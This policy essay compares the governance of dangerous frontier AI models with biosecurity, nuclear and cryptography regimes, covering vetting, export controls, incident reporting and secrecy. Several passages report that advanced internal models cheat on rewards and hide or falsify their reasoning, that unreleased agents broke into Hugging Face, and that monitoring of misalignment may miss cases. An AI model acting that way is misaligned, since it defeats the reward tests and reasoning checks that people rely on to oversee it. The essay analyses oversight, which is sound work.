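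Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", which means the classifiers also stop many requests that are probably harmless. As a hypothetical example, if one session in 10,000 were malicious, and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions and 99% of the malicious ones, only about one flagged session in 500 would be malicious. A company that banned or reported everybody its filters flagged would mostly punish innocent users, such as programmers and students. Passing the request to a weaker model harms an innocent user much less, so the developer can set the filter more strictly.

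Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This lets it look for attacks spread over many requests, each of which may look innocent. Select-agent laboratories must keep their records for three years. Thirty days looks short by comparison, since someone planning a biological attack might well take longer than a month, but customers' conversations contain far more private information than a laboratory's inventory.

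### Vetted users at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI put more weight on checking who the customer is. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* set out a pilot programme based on identity and trust, which began with GPT-5.3-Codex. In April 2026, the same month Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less when vetted users ask for help with security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed its verification checks.

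A wider programme helps more defenders, but its checks have to be lighter. Proof of identity reveals little about what a user intends. The FBI can search criminal and immigration records before a scientist handles anthrax, but a software company can't do the same for its users. Verification mainly helps the company by deterring misuse, because users who have shown a passport know that logged activity can be traced to them.

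OpenAI became more cautious with Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber ability. In September it gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, Fortune (2026) reported. The group included the US government and some companies from the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. The government also keeps its list of select-agent laboratories confidential, to avoid helping thieves find them, but a public body has the whole list and inspects the laboratories on it.

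OpenAI has a separate arrangement for biology. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme to give a less restricted version to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. Google has mostly offered vetted users specialised systems. In 2025 it invited research organisations to apply to test its AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses and experiments. That year it also offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals for research.

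### Too many users to vet

Select agents go to a few hundred laboratories, but more than a billion people use AI. If checking one person took an hour, checking a billion would take 500,000 officials a year. No developer could apply the select-agent system to all its customers, so tiered access depends on separating a few dangerous abilities from the rest and vetting only the people who need the dangerous ones.

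Harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in computer security. Few people have an honest reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, but every company with a website has a reason to look for flaws in its software. The request is often the same whether the code belongs to the person asking or to the intended victim. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop many defenders, as Anthropic acknowledged.

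Biology has this problem too, because vaccine researchers need the pathogen they are defending against. But a few laboratories can develop a vaccine for everyone, so a hospital doesn't have to keep anthrax to protect its patients from it. Similarly, when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, millions of computers install the update. This is a good argument for giving the makers of widely used software access first, though doing so doesn't help with programs that a hospital wrote for itself or with a badly configured network.

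Anthropic reported in June that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If the partners find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, extending their head start may help more than adding partners. But the head start can't last indefinitely, because Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

### The developer as a user

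All these rules concern outsiders, but the developer itself has the most freedom to use a model. Its staff can run the model before its release, without the filters and on as many chips as they like. Heloir Yan's blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic. Each version Anthropic offers keeps at least some safeguards, so the model without safeguards exists only inside the company.

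The select-agent rules apply even to biological agents that a laboratory grew itself. By the same reasoning, a developer should need something like a certificate to deploy a WMD-class model internally. The certificate would list the staff and AI agents that may use the model, the projects they may use it for and the machines it may run on. Someone outside the research team would have to approve changes. Researchers would find this irritating, since much of their work is unplanned. The select-agent system deals with this problem reasonably by approving a broad line of work once and requiring separate permission only for the most dangerous experiments.

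The question became urgent in November, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. One option was to keep the most capable models inside the company and sell products for business, science or mathematics that draw on them.

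The sources worried more about controlling the models than about customers misusing them. They said that models learn by trial and error to earn rewards in tests, and that more capable models are better at cheating to earn them. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These accounts are anonymous, and two dozen sources can't show how common such views are among thousands of staff.

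OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These address a complaint about haste, but not whether some models should stay internal. Anthropic was more direct on that question, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

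Anthropic is right about this, and the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence, because the models responsible were unreleased. Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it, so it is a strong response to uplift, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. It also leaves a very powerful tool with a few companies, makes their weights more attractive to thieves and prevents outside defenders from using the model. A developer that keeps a model internal needs stricter rules for its own staff than it would for a model it had judged safe to sell.

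### Whether to publish the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every other control in the table. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance is not equipped for the resulting risks. Under the select-agent rules, the equivalent would be sending plague bacteria to anyone who asked, without recording who received them.

A WMD-class finding seems to rule out open weights. Some people who download the model will remove its safeguards, so the developer has to judge it as if it had none. If the model is WMD-class without safeguards, publishing it permanently gives a WMD-class ability to everyone with suitable hardware. Before publishing any model near a threshold, the developer should fine-tune a copy for the dangerous task, as a hostile user would, and test that copy.

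Defenders of openness have several replies. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that outside scrutiny makes software more resilient, as it has with open operating systems and cryptography. It also asks whether restricting one supplier controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and cannot all rely on renting one. It argues that these users would turn to Chinese models if American developers stopped publishing weights.

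These are good arguments for open models in general. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can defend its network without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can cut it off. The arguments are much weaker for a model that has crossed a threshold. Scrutiny helps when the people who find a fault can correct it for everyone, but nobody can correct the copies of a model that criminals have already downloaded. The benefits also depend on the kind of danger. A defender can use an open model to repair software within days, but a society can't prepare for a new virus nearly as fast. A dangerous biological ability is therefore a stronger reason to withhold weights than a cyber ability of the same grade.

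R Street's question about control is harder to dismiss, because releasing a model adds little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available for download. But a developer who relies on this has to show that the other model is as capable, and the argument doesn't apply to the first model that dangerous. An article in Tech Policy Press sensibly argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

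A developer can also get some of the benefits of publishing a model's weights without releasing them. It can let outside researchers study the weights on its servers under supervision. It can then publish the model once defenders have repaired the flaws the model finds, though honest users will have to wait for it.

### Export controls on weights

Governments have long restricted exports of equipment for making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and for a short time American rules treated model weights similarly. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Exporting them to any country would have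 required a licence, which officials would have refused by default except for exports to 18 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany.

Another law firm, King & Spalding, noted that the rule did not cover open-weight models. Closed models had historically been more advanced, and American export law generally exempts published software. But a developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one data centre in India, while it could have published them worldwide without permission.

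The rule never took effect in practice because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and added new controls on chips and on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the export category for weights.

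Between those dates, the same administration used export law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after their release, it ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer. A select-agent laboratory would not have had this problem, because it knows who its people are before they start work.

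The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. It objected that one narrow failure did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the licence requirement for both models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to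 vetted partners.

Answering a foreigner's question may not count as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that American rules restrict the release of a technology, and that a customer who receives an answer never sees the weights. It compares the answer to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the original program from it. The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities from its answers. The law fits a transfer of the weights much better than it fits access, because a transfer would probably count as a release.

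Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, object to the policy as well as the law. They write that a deployed model "is not enriched uranium", because hundreds of millions of users depend on it and will look elsewhere if Washington can remove it overnight. They cite the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. Training a model takes longer than a day, so the order can have affected only when Z.ai released the model and how it advertised it. Their broader point about trust is more persuasive, particularly when applied to a foreign hospital or bank that had built Fable 5 into its defences.

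Governments may next restrict published weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Washington and Beijing had both signalled plans to do so. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. American courts might also treat weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers that question unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

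The American export control list currently has no entry for model weights, though the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June. A developer that wanted to treat its weights like a select agent would have to keep its own register of every copy, every country and every person with access, and decide for itself which transfers to refuse.

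## What must be reported and what must be kept secret

A developer that kept a register of every copy of a model, and of everyone with access to it, would have information that nobody else had. If it believed the model was WMD-class, it would have to tell the authorities far more than software companies usually do, and sometimes tell the public less. Nuclear power companies already have both duties. They must telephone the government within hours of a serious fault, and the government posts most of these notices online, but federal law forbids the companies to publish how they deploy their guards.

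### How quickly to report an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets reporting deadlines by the severity of the event. An operator that declares an emergency at a reactor must call the commission immediately, and within an hour at most. It has four hours to report an emergency shutdown of a running reactor, and eight to report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. For most of these events, a written report follows within 60 days. Few of the eight-hour events hurt anyone, but the commission wants them reported because other reactors may have the same fault.

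AI developers get much more time, and several of the triggers require that somebody has already come to harm.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury caused by stolen or altered weights, or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
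| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A list modelled on California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The European Union's code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches, including theft of weights; deaths; other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Two days for infrastructure, five for security breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

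California's definition has a serious gap, because the theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under this law, even though it could never get the copy back. The European code is better because it requires no injury and also covers a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

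California's list would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though at a nuclear plant it would surely count as a failed safeguard. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage presumably fell far short of the billion dollars at which a risk counts as catastrophic under California's law. The European code might have covered the break-in as a serious security breach.

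Fifteen days is also 45 times as long as the commission's slowest telephone deadline. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a developer may need days to understand what a model did. But a reactor operator first reports only what they know at the time of the call, and explains the event later. A developer could also call within a day, which would give its rivals a chance to check for the same intruder.

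### Reporting an ability before it does harm

None of these incident lists includes the discovery that a model can do something terrible. But under the select-agent rules, a hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample must notify officials immediately, even though it has had no accident and did not seek out the bacteria. By analogy, a developer would notify the government when a model crossed a capability threshold, or when the developer could no longer rule out that it had.

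The United States briefly had the beginnings of such a duty. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under a weaker rule in California, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. In Europe a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission therefore learns of models early, but the threshold doesn't measure what they can do.

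In 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed something closer to the anthrax rule. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities to a single government clearing house, which would alert the agencies able to prepare a defence. That year Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers also share safety-critical findings with one another and with independent experts, and vary the detail according to the recipient. For example, a software company might need to know that a model can break its browser, but would have no use for the model's virology scores.

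A central file on what each model can do would attract spies, so the clearing house would need strong security. A worse problem is that a company may stop testing its models if it expects the findings to hurt it. The government's export order on Fable 5 in June followed a report of one narrow weakness, and other developers may have concluded that it is safer not to know. To deal with the same problem, American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The law could give AI developers similar protection, provided it also required them to test.

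### Information that is secret from the moment it exists

Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it, as one must with most other official secrets. The government takes the rule to cover even a bomb design that a private citizen works out at home from library books.

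In 1979 the government tried to enforce this against *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin that planned to print an article explaining the main principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced the principle together from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He barred publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly preventing it would only curtail the magazine's freedom.

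The order lasted about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much the same thing, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on the case, so it remains unclear whether the Constitution allows the government to impose this kind of secrecy on private research.

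Some AI findings may already count as Restricted Data. If a model gave a workable bomb design, the design could be secret as soon as the model produced it, and a company testing its own model could create documents its staff weren't cleared to read. This is a good reason to leave tests of models' nuclear weapons knowledge to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, which has tested Anthropic's models since 2024.

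Extending the rule to every dangerous AI finding would be much harder. Congress could describe a bomb design fairly narrowly, but a training technique that makes a model better at designing viruses may also make it better at designing medicines. Researchers would often not know whether they had discovered a state secret. A reader of Morland's article also still needed plutonium to build a bomb, whereas someone who learns how to make a published model attack software may need only a rented computer. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for some AI findings than for many bomb designs, but secrecy is less likely to work.

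Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, nearly came under a similar rule. In the late 1970s Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, wanted powers over cryptographic research like those the Department of Energy had over atomic research. Academics protested, and in 1981 a study group settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. AI developers could adopt this far milder system without a change in the law.

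### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced the same question in 2011, but they had no born-secret rule. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

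In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers paused such experiments, and the pause ended up lasting a year. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because health officials could use the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, and he got one under protest.

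The board's original compromise would suit many AI findings. For example, a developer can publish that a model passed a dangerous-virology test without publishing the questions or the model's answers. But the dispute shows that someone has to decide in advance who may see the omitted details and how they will receive them, because neither a journal nor a company can set up a vetting system in the few weeks before publication. The board also had a chance to intervene because the H5N1 scientists submitted finished manuscripts to journals, whereas an AI company can post a finding the day it discovers it or never mention it.

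### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI developers faced a case of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Anyone who finds a shortcut to solving one of these problems weakens every system that relies on it. Governments have been preparing for one such shortcut, the quantum computer, by adopting "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

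Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics and had always been there. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

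The companies told the US government before any other outsider. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, according to the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Private conversations had begun in the summer. VandeHei adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

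The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) led with a more alarming phrase from the NSA. The two descriptions are compatible if the danger lies mostly in the future, but a bank manager could reasonably be unsure which to believe.

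The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a national security matter rather than a criminal one, and said people need not worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems and stressed in a notice the importance of its existing timetable.

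Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. He advised people to worry about RSA and elliptic curves, two very common families of encryption. Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published a different finding, a theoretical attack on mathematics used in some of the new standards. It had first shown that work to outside cryptographers and the government, and judged that it had no practical consequences for existing systems. Anthropic evidently decided what to publish based on whether a reader could put the result to use.

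### How long secrecy can help

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test for when an organisation has to worry about encryption. It is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs four years to switch is in trouble if an attack arrives within 24 years, because spies can record messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting them.

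A public warning shortens *y*, and hiding the method lengthens *z*. Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do both, which seems right. Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, and it would help defenders less than it appears, since the remedy is largely the same whichever algorithm is weak.

How much secrecy lengthens *z* depends on how soon someone else finds the same weakness. If the chance of that were 10% a month, the chance that someone had found it within *n* months would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is about 52% after seven months, at the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems, and over 99% by the end of 2030. The 10% is only an illustration, but the true figure may not be small, because two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

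Mathematical discoveries can stay secret for a few years or for much longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what is now called RSA encryption in 1973, and three academics in the United States reinvented it in 1977 without knowing about his work. In 1974 IBM's researchers found a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until around 1990. IBM had already built protection into its own cipher, so the secrecy did not harm that cipher's users. In 2026 the protection exists, but thousands of organisations still have to install it, and few will spend the money without a reason.

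### A pause on research and a first look at results

The government also tried to control the research itself, although accounts differ. Axios reported that the administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed such accounts on 8 December. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

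Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering three rules for AI companies. People doing sensitive cryptography would need government security clearances, the agency would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, called the effort doomed because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

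A first-look rule is much easier to defend than a clearance rule because it imposes a duty to report, like a hospital's duty to report anthrax, and lets the research continue. Clearances would exclude many of the foreign experts that AI companies employ, and one source warned that some could lose access to their own results. The legal basis for requiring clearances is also doubtful. The executive order that governs ordinary classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. A company's own mathematics doesn't obviously qualify, and Congress never gave cryptography the born-secret status that Inman wanted.

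### The NSA's unpublicised reviews

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name them or give the grounds. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and mostly approves of it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in August the NSA's deputy director had publicly discussed the agency's key role in the government's voluntary testing programme without saying which companies took part.

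The NSA has a strong claim to do this testing. It employs many expert code-breakers, and it can judge whether a model has rediscovered a secret technique without telling the model's developer that the technique exists. Some details of its tests must stay secret, but it is harder to see why the reviews themselves should be hidden. If the government rejected a model because of a dangerous ability, other developers would benefit from knowing what kind of ability to test for. And if the reviews were secret, nobody outside could object when officials treated one company more leniently than another, whatever legal power they were using.

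The Nuclear Regulatory Commission discloses in public letters whether its inspectors found weaknesses in a plant's physical security, but it doesn't publish the details. This is a sensible compromise, and the NSA could similarly publish how many models it reviewed each year, how many it held back and whether the concern was cyber, biological or something else. An enemy would learn very little from those figures.

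### What redaction did to Anthropic's risk report

Companies also decide what to keep from the public, and outsiders can seldom check those decisions. METR could do so for Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic published a redacted version and let METR read a fuller one.

METR's first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue aims the company never intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public version of the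 report suggested.

Anthropic may have had a decent reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what the monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them. But readers of the public version would have formed too favourable a view, with no way of knowing it. The company could have warned them that the missing examples were mostly unfavourable without describing any of them.

The terms of the review were another weakness. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part. It did neither, and in response to the company's comments METR changed only wording, clarifications and some of its methodology, not its conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism. The terms were better by November, when METR reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in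 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

That second review shows the gap more precisely. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but "about two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

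Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that confidential audits would make publication unnecessary, because the science of loss of control is too young. Accountants can audit a company in private because they agree on what a sound balance sheet looks like. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before an auditor's approval can mean much. Her argument applies less to biological uplift, where publishing the evidence could do harm.

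### Secrecy as a shield against criticism

Anyone who can keep dangerous information secret will be tempted to hide embarrassing information too. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told colleagues to keep secret any documents about radiation experiments on people that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The US executive order on classified information now forbids officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. A developer could adopt the same rule. California's SB 53 helps a little. A developer that redacts the safety documents it must publish has to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

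Such rules work only if someone who has seen the full version can complain. Since 1978 federal law has protected employees of nuclear companies and their contractors who report safety problems, including those who go straight to the regulator. AI companies have a poorer record. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, so they do little for employees who report dangerous but legal conduct.

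SB 53 protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed that someone had switched off monitoring would have to rely on older laws, as would most contractors.

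Security clearances could undo some of this. A cleared researcher who told a newspaper about a classified finding could go to prison, and even a report to California's attorney general might be illegal if nobody in that office had clearance to read it. If the NSA brings code-breaking research under such rules, researchers will need a cleared person outside both the company and the agency whom they can safely tell that a danger is being hidden.

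## Licences, inspectors and liability

An employee who reports a danger achieves little unless somebody outside the company can stop the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can stop work at an American nuclear plant, and the owner needs its permission to start the reactor. No American law yet requires frontier developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, though the Trump administration reviews some models and several members of Congress want much stricter oversight.

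### How a nuclear licence works

A company that wants to run a power reactor bears the burden of convincing the commission that the plant will be safe. The company files a safety analysis, usually thousands of pages long, which explains, for example, how the plant would cool its fuel if a main pipe broke and the power failed. The commission's engineers question the analysis, a committee of outside experts reviews it separately, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. Under the older procedure, a company needs a permit to build the plant and a separate licence to run it. A newer procedure combines the two, but the commission still checks the finished plant before the operator may load fuel.

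The first licence lasts up to 40 years. The operator can make minor changes without asking, but it must assess each one and apply for permission if the change would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally.

Each site normally has two or more resident inspectors, with offices there. They can go almost anywhere on the site without notice, and the commission usually moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the site's staff. The industry pays for the inspectors through fees, which cover nearly all of the commission's budget.

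The commission can also close a plant before anyone is harmed. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty for at least five months. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The commission learned of the problem from a tip, even though its own inspectors worked at the site, so inspectors cannot replace employees who can safely complain.

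### What IAEA inspectors can do

The IAEA's inspectors have a narrower task and much less power. They look only for diverted nuclear material, so a reactor can pass their inspection while being dangerously unsafe. They work under an agreement with the state, so they can't withhold a licence or close a plant. If the figures are inconsistent, the agency's board of 35 countries can report the state to the UN Security Council. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

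In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and confirmed that the declared material was there. They discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement, which states may choose to accept, that lets inspectors visit undeclared places on 24 hours' notice, or in some cases two hours' notice.

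An outside evaluator who tests only the models that a developer presents could miss a more capable version that the developer has not mentioned, or a copy without safeguards. An inspector therefore needs to see both the model the developer plans to sell and the records of its computing clusters, which show what it has trained and what it is running.

### Who would check AI models

The main voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start work before they know what to check.

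The Trump administration has a process for reviewing frontier models before wider release. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House gave a few technology companies the main points but did not publish the details, and that a non-profit, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publishes the plan its reviewers follow, so an applicant knows what it must prove. President Trump's June executive order on AI did not make testing compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the order to require tests for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and other risks.

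Anthropic (2026) published its own proposals that month. They would apply to a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a company would assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the company's most capable models, and would publish a review. The company would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt, which would close the gap in California's law.

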